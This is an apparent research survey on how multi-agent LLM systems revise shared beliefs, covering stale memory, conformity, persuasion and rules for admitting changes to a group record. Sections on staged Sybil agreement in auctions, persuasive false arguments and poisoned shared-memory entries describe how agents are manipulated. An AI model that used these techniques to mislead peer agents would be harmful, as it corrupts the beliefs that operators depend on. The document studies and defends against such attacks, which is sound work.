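Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models tested, with 55.2% overall. Qwen3.5-27B came second with 31.3%, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Gemini's results depended heavily on the kind of probe and on how the new fact related to the old one:

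| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct question | Loaded request | Open task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact replaces the old one (a move from Seattle to Portland) | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| New fact undermines the old one indirectly (the broken leg) | 69% | 14% | 55% |

Agents look best on the direct question, which is also the one a builder is most likely to ask. Messages between agents are more like the loaded request. If Planner writes "now that billing can move, schedule the shutdown", Planner is assuming D, and Operator has to object without being asked whether D is true.

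Checking that an agent has seen the new fact is also not enough. LightMem, one of the memory systems tested, retrieved the newer evidence for 67.8% of the open tasks, but when it did, 78.6% of the answers still failed. So even if a log records that Operator read Reader's withdrawal, Operator may not have acted on it.

Chao and colleagues also built a prototype, CUPMem, that looks for old memories to retire whenever new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, the best in the study, but scored only 32% and 43% on the two sets of open tasks. The public code repository *STALE and CUP-Mem* contains the scripts for generating and scoring the scenarios.

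Something has changed in every *STALE* scenario, so an agent that distrusted all its old memories could pass many of the questions, and the benchmark would not detect that it had withdrawn too many beliefs. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that leaves a team and returns after four teammates have changed the shared state. It gives separate scores for how much still-valid information the agent keeps and how much outdated information it rejects. In one setting, an agent that returned with an empty memory had an overall accuracy of 96.4%, although it had kept none of the valid information.

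Xiong and colleagues report 88.8% on *STALE*'s indirect scenarios, using Gemini 3 Flash and their own method for filtering a returning agent's memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on the same kind of scenario, but the scores are not directly comparable because Xiong and colleagues recast the scenarios as an agent returning to a team. In that form, a simple baseline with Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3%.

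### Instability, conformity and persuasion

In a group, an agent may also change its answer because the others disagree with it. To tell this apart from ordinary wavering, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately. They took 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Each agent then answered again under three conditions, starting from its original answer each time. It saw nothing from the other agents, or their answers only, or their answers and reasoning. By comparing the three results, Hao and colleagues could sort the changes:

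- Instability is a change that happens even when the agent sees nothing from the others.
- Conformity is a switch to another agent's answer by an agent that held firm when alone, after it has seen only the others' answers.
- Persuasion is a switch to another agent's answer that happens only once the agent has read the reasoning. (Hao and colleagues call this "reasoning-only peer adoption".)

| | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
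|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instability | 1,923 | 37.0% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Conformity | 960 | 18.5% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Persuasion | 487 | 9.4% | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| No change under any condition | 1,687 | 32.4% | | | |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% | | | |

Agents changed 2,436 answers after seeing what the others had answered, but only 960 of these changes count as conformity when compared with a control that had no peers. Attributing all 2,436 to the other agents would overstate their influence by a factor of about two and a half. Agents conformed in 29.3% of the 3,277 pairs where they kept their answer in the control.

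Conformity did slightly more good than harm here, while persuasion did slightly more harm than good. A rule blocking every answer change made without new evidence would have prevented 295 new errors but also 349 corrections. In a separate experiment on 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o was easily swayed on them, it adopted a wrong answer 64.4% of the time when one other agent merely stated it, and 87.0% when that agent gave a plausible but false argument for it.

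The sorting depends on the control, which Hao and colleagues ran once per pair. An agent that kept its answer in the control by chance and wavered on the next run could therefore count as conforming. The control's wording also matters. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. A withdrawal that ends with "please reconsider your plans" could thus lead agents to change unrelated conclusions.

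The rates also vary a lot between models. Instability was 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer answers (47.8%) when it could see what the others thought. Among pairs where the model kept its answer when alone, conformity works out at about 22% for DeepSeek and 39% for Qwen.

Letting the GPT-4o agents read each other's reasoning did not improve the accuracy of the group's final answers. A majority vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions, the same as when each agent reconsidered alone, and the exchange used 57% more tokens.

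### Groups that remember the same thing wrongly

Conformity matters more if the error outlasts the conversation. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, asked 13 models 4,838 questions, first on their own and then after a group of other agents had argued for a wrong answer. In some runs these agents had no particular roles, while in others each had one, such as supplying invented details, posing as an expert, or voicing doubts before agreeing. Xu and colleagues questioned the model either right after the conversation or later, when it had only a summary to rely on.

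Every model made more mistakes immediately after the conversation. With the role-playing group, GPT-5's error rate rose from 17.6% to 41.6%, and Qwen3-235B's rose from 25.5% to 74.8%. Models differed in what they retained. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after a conversation with the group without roles.

| | Straight after the conversation | From a summary |
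|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |

(Some published figures for summaries of the role-playing conversations do not fit together. GPT-5 supposedly lost only 1.7% of its correct answers, yet had an error rate of 39.3%. Losing so few could not have raised it above about 19%.)

The other agents followed a script, so the experiment shows how readily one agent adopts an error that the rest of the group already shares. It doesn't show how often groups arrive at such errors by themselves, or what happens when an unintentional mistake passes from one agent to the next in a pipeline.

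Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy and report that they reduced the effect by 74.4% on average. One was a prompt telling the model to settle on an answer from its own knowledge and to demand proof before changing it. This cut GPT-4o's losses immediately after a conversation with the group without roles from 46.0% to 17.8%. The other was fine-tuning, which reduced the share of correct answers Llama lost to the role-playing group from 99.5% to 18.2% when the training examples showed how to resist false claims. But this version had learned to reject whatever the group said. When the other agents argued for the right answer, it abandoned 38.5% of the answers it had originally got right. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced this to 1.1%, while losses to the role-playing group were only slightly higher, at 21.5%.

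Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found the same trade-off for prompts. They tested 23 open-weight models with groups that were unanimously wrong and groups that were unanimously right. Four wrong agents overturned 22.8% of correct answers on a general-knowledge test and 71.0% on questions of pure factual recall. All five prompts that demanded an immediate answer either had little effect or made models less willing to accept correct answers as well as wrong ones. On the general-knowledge test, the strongest of these prompts made models 7.9 points better at keeping right answers and 15.3 points worse at accepting them from others.

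Reasoning before answering improved both, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects such as mathematics where a model can work out the answer. It did not help with recall. The billing agents mostly cannot work out the answer either. Planner knows P only because Reader said so, and it cannot work out by reasoning what the payment service accepts. A prompt that makes Planner stand by its own beliefs might even make it ignore Reader's withdrawal. Hussain and Nielbo expect that letting an agent look the answer up would help in such cases, but they have not tested it.

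Most of these models are no longer among the strongest. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six newer ones: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times. It then chose between two words, both alone and after reading that other participants had all picked its less preferred word.

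All six models conformed, but only towards answers they found plausible. With ten other participants, the less-favoured word gained 49 percentage points if the model had sometimes written it unprompted. It gained 30 points if the model had never written it but it meant nearly the same as the favourite, and none if it gave the sentence a very different meaning. In the first case, the gain ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

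The experiment used only ten sentences, and several words could reasonably fill each blank, so switching was often not a mistake. It suggests that strong models are easiest to sway when the options are about equally good. The experiment doesn't show how they handle withdrawals, and they may over-withdraw much less than the ten small models did.

### A test for the billing agents

A builder can combine these designs in one test of Reader, Planner and Operator. The test should run in a copy of the system where the command to shut down the version-1 link only writes a line to a log.

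1. Bring the agents to the starting point, where Reader has announced P, Planner has announced D and Operator plans S. In half of the runs, put the successful trial call T in Operator's records. Check that all the agents hold the beliefs they should, because an agent that never accepted D can't show whether it would give it up properly.
2. Make several copies of the conversation and continue each with a different message, as in the table below.
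3. When the agents have finished exchanging messages, question each of them, including Reader. Ask directly whether the job can move. Make a loaded request, such as "since billing can move, draft the shutdown notice". Then set an open task, such as planning tonight's maintenance. Use a fresh copy for each, since one question can give away the answer to the next.
4. Let Operator carry out its plan, and check the log for a shutdown.
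5. Have the agents summarise the conversation, and question them again with only the summary in view.

The builder should write down the right outcomes before the first run.

| Message | No trial call | Trial call in Operator's records |
|---|---|---|
| Reader withdraws P | everyone drops P and D, and Operator cancels S | Operator keeps D and S and cites the call |
| Reader asks everyone to check their plans again | no change | no change |
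| Another agent says the job can't move, without a reason | no change, or Operator asks why before acting | no change, or Operator asks why before acting |
| A list of test servers arrives that includes Reader's page, and nobody withdraws P | same as when Reader withdraws P | same as when Reader withdraws P |

With the trial call, agents may also keep believing P, as long as they cite the call and not the page. Planner should drop D until Operator tells it about the call. Whether Planner must then readopt D depends on the group's standard of consistency.

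If Operator shuts down after Reader withdraws P, and there was no trial call, it has missed a correction. If it drops D despite the call, it is over-withdrawing. Changes after the request to check again are instability, and the other rows should be compared with them. For example, if Operator drops D in 30 of 100 runs after the withdrawal, despite the trial call, and in 25 of 100 after only the request to check, the withdrawal itself accounts for few of the failures, and rewording it will not help much. Changes after the unexplained denial, beyond those in the control, are conformity. To test for persuasion, the builder can add a version in which the denial comes with a false but plausible argument.

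Listing a plan's assumptions helps in grading the open task, because a plan may depend on P without mentioning it. For example, the plan may assign nobody to watch the version-1 link. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) lists the premises of draft answers and marks each as valid, stale or unknown.

A handful of runs is not enough. If Operator never wrongly shuts down the link in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at a 95% confidence level. With 100 such runs, that limit falls to 3%. Some runs should change the wording, move the trial call earlier or later in the history, or add more unrelated conversation, since an agent may pass one version only because of how it is worded. Instability alone ranged from 12% to 74% between models, so the builder should repeat the whole test whenever the model behind any agent changes.

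## Rules for accepting a revision into the group's record

Given the test results in the previous section, a builder has little reason to let a language model decide when a belief should change. Four designs from 2026 leave much of that decision to an ordinary program and keep the official beliefs in a record outside the language models. The agents can argue freely, but their messages only propose changes, and the program decides which changes enter the record. If Operator's shutdown command depends on the record and not on the conversation, a persuasive message alone can't cut the version-1 link.

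### Contracts and evidence tokens

Alqithami (2026), in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, works this design out in the most detail. For each agent, the record holds a probability for every possible answer to a question. A contract, written before the discussion starts, has four parts:

- triggers, which are conditions for changing the record, such as "a valid token contradicts P"
- an update rule for each trigger, such as "divide the odds of P by 4"
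- a priority order, in case several triggers hold at once
- a fallback, which applies when no trigger holds.

An evidence token is a record of something a program can check, such as a tool's output or a passage from an approved source. (It has nothing to do with the tokens that measure the length of a text.) It should carry a signature, a time and the task it belongs to. A program called the router holds the probabilities and processes each agent's incoming messages as follows:

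1. It collects the tokens and discards any with the wrong format or a bad signature.
2. It finds the triggers that hold and selects the one with the highest priority.
3. It identifies the tokens that satisfy this trigger and checks that they are enough.
4. It applies the update rule, or the fallback if no trigger holds or a check fails.
5. It logs the inputs and the result, with a certificate that lists the trigger and its tokens.

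A valid token still needs a label marking it as supporting or contradicting P. A fixed rule can label a tool's output. For a retrieved passage, Alqithami suggests using a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, but that model can be wrong.

The router calculates the new probabilities itself. In a weaker version, the agent reports its own new probability and the router checks only the certificate, so an agent could cite a sound token and then report any number.

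Suppose Planner's record assigns probability 0.6 to P, "the service accepts version 2". Another agent writes, "Everyone agrees that the service rejects version 2", and attaches no token. No trigger holds, so the router applies the fallback, which moves each probability a tenth of the way towards an even split. The probability of P falls to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59. The result would be the same if ten agents had sent the message in that round.

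In the next round, an agent sends the signed output of a version-2 request that the live service refused. This token contradicts P, so the router divides the odds of P by 4:

0.59 / (0.59 + 4 × 0.41) ≈ 0.265

The record now favours not-P, and the certificate points to the refused request. The numbers come from Alqithami's example of a disputed news claim.

### What the contract guarantees

The main result is that, without valid tokens, the leading answer cannot change and its probability cannot rise, however long the agents talk. Every trigger requires a valid token, so without one the router always applies the fallback. The fallback shrinks the gap between any two answers' probabilities by a tenth, which keeps the answers in the same order and lowers the highest probability.

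The proof assumes that the list of answers is fixed and finite, the router calculates as specified, every trigger requires a valid token, and the fallback has the two properties just described. Under these assumptions, any change of leading answer leaves a certificate with at least one valid token in the log. If the triggers and update rules depend only on tokens, a message's wording and sender make no difference.

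A router that sometimes overlooks valid tokens keeps the guarantee but delays corrections. If it overlooks a token 80% of the time and the agents resend it every round, the correction takes five rounds on average. Accepting a bad token is more serious. Alqithami proves that when a correct record first becomes wrong, at least one of five things has happened, which gives an auditor a list to work through:

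- The router miscalculated.
- It accepted a certificate that should have failed a check.
- It used a token that was out of date or belonged to another task.
- A token or its label was false.
- The update rule gave a wrong result from sound evidence.

The guarantee also interferes with withdrawals. Suppose Planner started with P at 50%, and a token for Reader's web page, W, raised it to 80%. Reader then announces, without attaching a token, that it is withdrawing W. The router applies the fallback, and P falls to 77%. If no further tokens arrive, P falls to 74.3% in the next round and keeps approaching 50% without reaching it. P therefore stays the leading answer although nobody has evidence for it.

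Alqithami lists revocation among the matters that need further formal treatment. One solution would be to make a signed withdrawal a type of token with its own trigger. The update rule would then recalculate the record from its starting value and the remaining tokens. One of Alqithami's simulations already recalculates from the starting value, so a builder would mainly have to add the trigger.

### What the experiments found

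In the first test, agents had no evidence to exchange. KAIROS is a benchmark that measures how other agents' answers influence a model. On 3,000 of its questions, GPT-4o scored 72.4% alone and 69.8% after it had seen the others' answers and reflected. It changed 697 answers, 327 of them from right to wrong, 249 from wrong to right, and 121 from one wrong answer to another. No message carried a valid token, so the contract restored all 697 original answers, including the 249 that GPT-4o had corrected, and accuracy returned to 72.4%. Under these rules, any model would have returned to its solo accuracy.

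In the second test, the agents received evidence. Alqithami used 200 claims from SciFact, where the task is to judge whether scientific abstracts support a claim, contradict it, or contain too little information to tell. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. In some conditions it also read three messages, written by a language model, that argued against its first answer.

| Condition | Accuracy |
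|---|---|
| Model alone | 49.0% |
| Persuasive messages | 23.5% |
| Retrieved passages | 61.5% |
| Retrieved passages and persuasive messages | 33.5% |
| The same, with the contract | 53.0% |

In the last condition, the router admitted the model's answer from the fourth condition only if a valid token agreed with it and the answer cited that token's document. Otherwise, it kept the model's first answer. The router admitted 51 answers, of which 31 were right. Compared with the model alone, the contract corrected 20 answers and made 12 correct ones wrong, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.215).

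Under persuasion, the contract raised accuracy by almost 20 points. Without persuasion, plain retrieval did better than the contract. Most of the protection came from the choice of fallback answer. When the router fell back on the answer the model gave after reading only the persuasive messages, accuracy dropped to 29.5%, although the router admitted the same 51 answers.

The labelling model took a side on 108 claims and was right on only 54 of them. Alqithami had aimed for 80% accuracy on such labels when tuning the thresholds, but no setting reached it. The labels also could not justify a move to "not enough information", which was the right answer for 77 of the 200 claims. A withdrawal usually calls for such a move.

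### Agreement that somebody has staged

A contract may require several tokens before a large change, in which case the router must determine whether the tokens are independent. Li and colleagues give the example of a seller who controls a group of agents in an online auction. The agents bid, comment and signal urgency, and an honest buyer concludes that many people want the item, though the buyer has learned nothing about the item. This is a Sybil attack, the use of many false identities, and it can succeed even if every message is signed, since the seller can sign for each agent.

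Li and colleagues propose that a group's agreement should influence an agent only as far as it passes four checks: whether the sources are independent, whether evidence supports the claim, whether the senders seem to be coordinating, and whether they come from different parts of the network. Their procedure has a language model turn each message into a proposed change with its evidence. A program then traces the sources back to their roots and treats sources with the same root as dependent, much as an agent does with origin labels. It also limits how far a belief can move in one step:

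B = ηQ(1 − u)(1 − r)

Here Q is the quality of the verified evidence, from 0 to 1, and u is the uncertainty about the claim. r measures signs of pressure, such as urgency or unsupported repetition, and η sets the overall scale. With η = 1, Q = 0.5, u = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the limit is 0.2, so a message that would raise a belief from 0.5 to 0.9 raises it only to 0.7. The uncertainty factor is odd because it sets a lower limit for agents that are less sure about a claim, when new evidence should usually move them more.

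The program can accept a proposed change in full, limit its size, reject it, or quarantine it. No agent may act on a quarantined change or pass it on until someone has verified it. The program quarantines changes with missing or conflicting information about their source. If D, "the billing job can move", reached the record without a traceable source, Operator would have to leave the version-1 link running until somebody checked, because waiting usually does less harm than a wrong shutdown.

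While Reader's withdrawal of P is in quarantine, P stays in the record and the other agents continue to rely on it. It would be safer to suspend P, and any irreversible plan that rests on it, until the check is done. The limit on step size also applies to decreases, so a poorly documented withdrawal could leave much of a false belief in place.

Li and colleagues tested the procedure over four rounds, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, on 240 attacks and 219 legitimate changes that the agent had approved. The attacks included repeated messages from one source and many small changes that together went beyond the evidence.

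| Safeguard | Attacks that changed the record | Legitimate changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of trusted sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier trained on source information | 20 | 10 |
| Full procedure | 0 | 0 |
| Full procedure without two checks | 74 | 0 |

The two checks removed in the last row trace shared sources and compare a belief's total movement with the total evidence. Without them, the procedure stopped no attacks, so the limit on single steps gave no protection in this test. Because the experiment removed both checks together, it doesn't show which mattered more. The attacks were also the kinds these checks are built to catch, and the program had good information about sources. In an easier test by Li and colleagues, with 400 attacks on an agent's choice of tools, a simple list of trusted tools also stopped every attack.

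### Screening entries to a shared memory

Meng, Narvekar and colleagues (2026), in *EquiMem*, do without votes, tokens and judgements by language models. Their system screens what agents write to a shared memory during a debate and measures how much a new entry would disturb it. For a memory that agents search by similarity of meaning, it calculates two scores from 0 to 1:

- The first is low if the entry sits close to unusually many existing ones, because it would then turn up in many searches.
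- For the second, the system picks at random one search that each of the other agents already has waiting. It compares the top results with and without the entry, and the score is low if they change a lot.

The system multiplies the scores, takes the square root, and admits the entry if the result is at least the median score of recently admitted entries. Admitted entries with lower scores get less weight in later searches.

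In one debate, agents were asked whether the directors of *Jaws* and *E.T.* were born in the same city. Steven Spielberg directed both, but one agent proposed a note that Tobe Hooper had directed *E.T.* The note would have replaced a correct entry as the top result of another agent's search for the film's director. Its scores of 0.31 and 0.18 combine to 0.24, below the threshold of 0.52. A language model that audited the note by itself rated it 0.78 and accepted it.

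Meng and colleagues compared the system with up to four alternatives in 48 combinations of benchmark, debate framework and type of memory, using Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. It came first in all 48. On questions that need several facts, for instance, the system scored 56.4% in one set-up, against 42.1% for the next-best safeguard and 32.3% with no safeguard. When three of six agents were hostile, the system's performance fell by 9 to 16%, compared with 19 to 35% for auditing by a language model and for a filter for unusual text. Screening added 3 to 4% to the running time with six agents and 5.5% with ten.

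The method has a serious weakness with corrections because it judges an entry by how well it fits what is already in memory. If the memory holds P and several notes that rest on it, Reader's correction would change everybody's search results, so it is likely to score badly. If the note about Hooper had entered the memory first and others had repeated it, a correction naming Spielberg could have failed in the same way.

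Meng and colleagues list three other failures. In a nearly empty memory, any entry receives the maximum score. A false note that Alice's new job was in New York scored 0.70 and passed the 0.55 threshold, because four of the five other agents shared the model's tendency to associate new jobs with New York. The system also rejected a correct but redundant note that an apple was "inside" a fridge, because the memory used "located in". They attribute all three failures to the data and expect them to fade as the memory grows, but the problem with corrections may get worse, because more entries will depend on the mistake being corrected.

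### Adjusting how easily a stance moves

The *Belief Engine* of Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026) is a tool for simulating debates, so it doesn't try to keep falsehoods out. It stores each agent's stance on one proposition as a number from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). A language model extracts the arguments from each message, and either that model or a separate classifier rates each argument's strength s from 0 to 1. An argument in favour multiplies the odds by 1 + su, and one against divides them by the same amount, where the setting u, called uptake, controls how strongly new arguments count. For the arguments an agent starts with, a second setting a, called anchoring, replaces u. The stance is then (odds − 1)/(odds + 1).

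Suppose Planner starts with one argument of strength 0.8 for moving the billing job. With a = 1, its odds are 1.8. It then hears two arguments against the move, with strengths 0.6 and 0.5. With u = 0.4, the odds fall to 1.8/(1.24 × 1.2) ≈ 1.21 and the stance is 0.09, slightly in favour of the move. With u = 1, they fall to 1.8/(1.6 × 1.5) = 0.75 and the stance is −0.14, against it.

The engine recalculates the stance from all active arguments, so a program could handle a withdrawal by archiving the argument that rests on W, which would remove its effect. The engine already archives the weaker of two similarly worded arguments on the same side so that repetition doesn't count twice. But similar wording doesn't prove a shared source. If Reader and Planner described independent evidence for P in similar words, the engine would keep only one argument, and would have to restore the other if that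 one were withdrawn.

Yang and colleagues gave agents 15 rounds of counter-arguments on compulsory voting, using an older, incremental version of the rule. All the agents started with a stance of about 0.93. GPT-4o-mini ended at 0.81 with an uptake of 0.2 and at −0.49 with an uptake of 1. In 150 debates between agents that began on opposite sides, the final gap in stance averaged 0.53 with the engine, 1.12 when a prompt told agents to reconsider, and 1.02 when they also retrieved earlier arguments. A smaller gap means the agents agreed more, which isn't necessarily an improvement.

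Yang and colleagues also replayed the arguments that 2,495 people had received in online discussions and predicted their final opinions. The engine's typical error was 0.466, slightly lower than the 0.489 from assuming that nobody had changed their mind. The improvement over that assumption was much larger for the 542 people who had moved in the direction of the arguments they received (0.395 against 0.718), but a builder can identify these people only afterwards. Yang and colleagues accept that the stance follows a rule the researcher chose, and claim only that this makes changes easier to control and audit.

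### Costs and replies

The four designs check different things, and this affects what happens to a correction.

| Design | What the program checks | What happens to a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Alqithami | Whether a valid token triggers the change | It needs its own type of token |
| Li and colleagues | Where the evidence comes from and whether it justifies the size of the change | The program may limit it or hold it in quarantine |
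| Meng and colleagues | How much the entry disturbs the memory | It may fail if many entries rest on the claim |
| Yang and colleagues | How strong an argument is and whether it repeats another | It works if the program archives the right argument |

A contract that demands a token also blocks useful arguments. If Reader holds p, Planner holds "if p then q" and Operator holds not-q, an agent can find the contradiction by reasoning alone, but the contract would block its argument because it has no token. A builder could have a program check the derivation and issue a token, but this works only for arguments that a program can check.

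Alqithami replies that the contract governs which changes are admissible and doesn't promise better accuracy. Alqithami also recommends a low-priority trigger for valid evidence of an unforeseen kind, which would leave the current belief unchanged or slightly weaken it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards can block too much, and they measured the trade-off in a test with images and text. A strict version let an unsafe response through in 3.7% of deceptive cases but blocked 25.1% of harmless ones, while the figures for a milder version were 8.2% and 2.5%.

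Labels can also be wrong together. In one of Alqithami's simulations, 25 agents shared five tokens, each with a 20% chance of a wrong label. When the errors were independent, the agents' final accuracy was 91.5% if the contract required three tokens on the same side, but 51.1% if it required all five, because the router then blocked many good corrections. When the five labels were either all right or all wrong, accuracy was 84.0% under both requirements, so the stricter rule gave no extra protection. In both cases, an updater with the same evidence and no gate did as well as the three-token contract, so the gain over the agents' starting accuracy of 25.8% came from the evidence.

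One remedy is to have several validators sign each token. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of controlling each of five validators, the chance of controlling at least three is about 0.9%. Alqithami points out that this calculation doesn't cover honest validators that make the same mistake. Meng and colleagues suggest using different models to reduce shared mistakes, which helps only to the extent that the models' errors differ.

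The router is a single point of failure, since an attacker who controls it can write anything into the record. An attacker can also slow it down by flooding it with valid but irrelevant tokens. Alqithami limits how much the router checks per round, after which it applies the fallback or defers the decision, so a flood could still delay a correction. A complete log would help guard against a dishonest router by letting others recalculate each step. Alternatively, agents could attach mathematical proofs that they applied the update rule correctly, so the router would not need to run the calculation.

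The published code falls far short of this because its logs are not tamper-evident and anyone who alters a SciFact token can recompute its plain checksum. Li and colleagues also rely on a trustworthy registry of sources and leave tests with forged or corrupted entries for later. Until such tests exist, Operator should require evidence beyond an entry in the record, such as a new trial call to the live service, before it shuts down the link.

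## Checking that repeated revision settles

Suppose Planner believes that the payment service accepts version 2 (P), and Operator believes that it doesn't (not-P). Each follows a rule to adopt the other's view, and a scheduler runs both at the same time to save time. Each reads the other's last message, so Planner switches to not-P and Operator switches to P. They swap again in every later round until the scheduler stops. If they take turns instead, Planner adopts not-P, Operator then finds that they agree, and neither changes its belief again.

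An exchange settles when the agents' beliefs stop changing. This pair settles if the agents take turns, but the order in which they speak determines what they end up believing. If Operator had gone first, both would have ended up believing P. Neither outcome depends on evidence about the service, so a builder has to check both that an exchange settles and why the agents end up with the beliefs they do.

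### When every announcement is true

In the swap, one agent is always passing on a falsehood. An agent that hears P, then not-P, then P again, and trusts each message strongly, will also reverse its beliefs for ever, as Smets points out in *Learning by Questions and Answers*. It is more surprising that an agent can loop when everything it hears is true. Baltag and Smets study an agent that has finitely many possibilities in mind, ranks them by plausibility, and receives an endless series of true announcements. The result depends on how it responds to them:

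- Updates, which delete every possibility that doesn't fit, always settle. An update that changes anything deletes at least one possibility, and there are only finitely many to delete.
- Radical upgrades, which move every fitting possibility above the rest, settle the agent's plain beliefs, meaning what it believes now. Its conditional beliefs, meaning what it would believe if it learned something further, may change for ever.
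- Conservative upgrades, which move only the most plausible fitting possibilities to the top, may not settle even the plain beliefs.

An announcement that is only about facts has no further effect when the agent hears it again. The loops come from announcements about the agent's own beliefs, because revising those beliefs changes which possibilities fit the announcement.

In the voter example, the pollster Charles ranks Mary's options as Democrat, then no vote, then Republican, and she will in fact vote Republican. An informer tells him, "Either Mary will vote Republican, or you are wrong about whether she will vote Democrat." This is true because its first half is true. Charles responds with a conservative upgrade, and then hears the same sentence again:

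| Hearing | Ranking before | Possibilities that fit | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Democrat, no vote, Republican | no vote, Republican | no vote, Democrat, Republican |
| Second | no vote, Democrat, Republican | Democrat, Republican | Democrat, no vote, Republican |

When Charles first hears the sentence, he believes that Mary will vote Democrat. If she doesn't vote, he is wrong, so "no vote" fits the sentence. It is the most plausible possibility that fits, so he moves it to the top. When he hears the sentence again, he believes that she won't vote Democrat. Now "Democrat" would make him wrong, so it fits, and he moves it back to the top. He is back where he started, so the third hearing will have the same effect as the first.

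"Republican" fits both times, but a more plausible option always fits too, so "Republican" never moves up in Charles's ranking. Yet the first two announcements together rule out everything except "Republican". Charles could work this out if he had kept both messages, but he keeps only their effects on his ranking.

With radical upgrades, the same sentence would lead him to the truth. To make him loop, the informer needs a sentence about his conditional beliefs: "Either Mary will vote Republican, or, if you ruled that out, you would be wrong about whether she will vote Democrat." Charles's ranking then goes through these stages:

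1. Democrat, no vote, Republican (the start)
2. no vote, Republican, Democrat
3. Republican, Democrat, no vote
4. Republican, no vote, Democrat
5. Republican, Democrat, no vote, and so on, alternating between the last two.

From the third stage on, Charles correctly believes that Mary will vote Republican, and only second place keeps changing. The changes are harmless if he acts on his plain belief, but a contingency plan for the case where she doesn't vote Republican would change at every hearing.

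Baltag and Smets prove that if an agent uses updates or radical upgrades and hears true answers to an endless series of questions, it eventually reaches a point after which it would answer all the later questions correctly. If the answers contain enough information to single out the truth, it ends up believing the whole truth. But with radical upgrades it never knows it has got there, because another revision is always possible. So a builder shouldn't rely on an agent's own report that it has finished revising.

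Software that resends messages can create a loop of this kind by accident. The message "You are wrong about P" corrects Planner the first time. If the acknowledgement gets lost and the software resends the message, Planner will switch back to P if it takes the message at face value. The message "The service does not accept version 2" can arrive repeatedly without harm. Announcements should therefore describe the service, not the receiver's beliefs about it.

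These results concern one agent. *Group belief dynamics under iterated revision* (2009), an earlier paper by the same two logicians, examines whether a group's beliefs settle or cycle when all its members hear the same announcements. It starts from the muddy children puzzle, in which each child can see whether the others have mud on their foreheads but can't see their own. Their father says that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows their own state. If two children are muddy, each sees only one muddy face. When the other muddy child can't answer the first question, each realizes that the other must also see a muddy face, which can only be their own.

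The puzzle normally assumes common knowledge that every announcement is true. The 2009 paper assumes only that the announcements are true and that everyone commonly believes them. This is closer to the situation of Planner and Operator when they hear from Reader. A child who accepts an announcement without being certain of it can rank possibilities lower but cannot delete them, so the argument that updates always settle no longer applies. Charles's loops can also occur in a group, since any member could be in his position.

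### Agents that revise by listening to each other

So far the announcements have come from outside the group. *Belief Revision Games* (Schwind, Inoue and colleagues, 2015) studies groups whose only input is each other's beliefs. A belief revision game consists of a set of agents, a list of who hears whom, a finite set of basic claims, and a starting belief and revision policy for each agent. Despite the name, the agents make no choices and there are no winners. At every step, all the agents revise at once, each using the current beliefs of the agents it hears, called its neighbours. An agent with no neighbours never changes its beliefs.

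The policies rely on merging, which combines several agents' beliefs into one consistent view. If the beliefs are consistent with each other, the merged view contains all of them. If they conflict, a common method is to choose the possibilities with the smallest total distance from the agents' beliefs, where the distance is the number of basic claims that would have to change.

Schwind and colleagues define six policies and test them for two properties. A policy settles if every game reaches a fixed state when all the agents use it. It is responsive if an agent always gives up some belief when its beliefs contradict those of every neighbour and the neighbours' beliefs are consistent with one another.

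| Policy | Always settles | Responsive |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the neighbours' merged view | no | yes |
| 2. Accept the neighbours' merged view, and stay as close as possible to one's old beliefs | no | yes |
| 3. Merge one's own beliefs with each neighbour's, all as equals | no | depends on the merging method |
| 4. Merge one's own beliefs with the neighbours' merged view, as equals | no | yes |
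| 5. Keep one's own beliefs, and add what fits from the neighbours' merged view | yes | no |
| 6. Keep one's own beliefs, and choose among the possibilities they leave open by closeness to the neighbours | yes | no |

Policies 5 and 6 can give different results. Suppose Operator believes only P. One neighbour believes that P is true and that the account has a quota, another believes not-P, and a third believes not-P and that there is no quota. If merging picks the possibility that agrees with the most neighbours, their merged view is not-P and no quota, which agrees with two of the three. Under policy 5, Operator adds nothing because this view contradicts its belief in P. Under policy 6, Operator considers only possibilities in which P is true. Among these, having a quota agrees with one neighbour and having no quota agrees with none, so Operator adds the belief that there is a quota.

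In the paper's main example, three students discuss which topics will be in an exam. Bob exchanges messages with Alice and Charles (a different Charles from the pollster), who don't know each other. Alice believes that binary search won't come up but bubble sort will. Bob believes that binary search will come up, and that if bubble sort comes up, quick sort will too. Charles believes only that binary search won't come up. All three use policy 3 and the distance method.

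| Step | Alice | Bob | Charles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no binary search; bubble sort | binary search; if bubble sort, then quick sort | no binary search |
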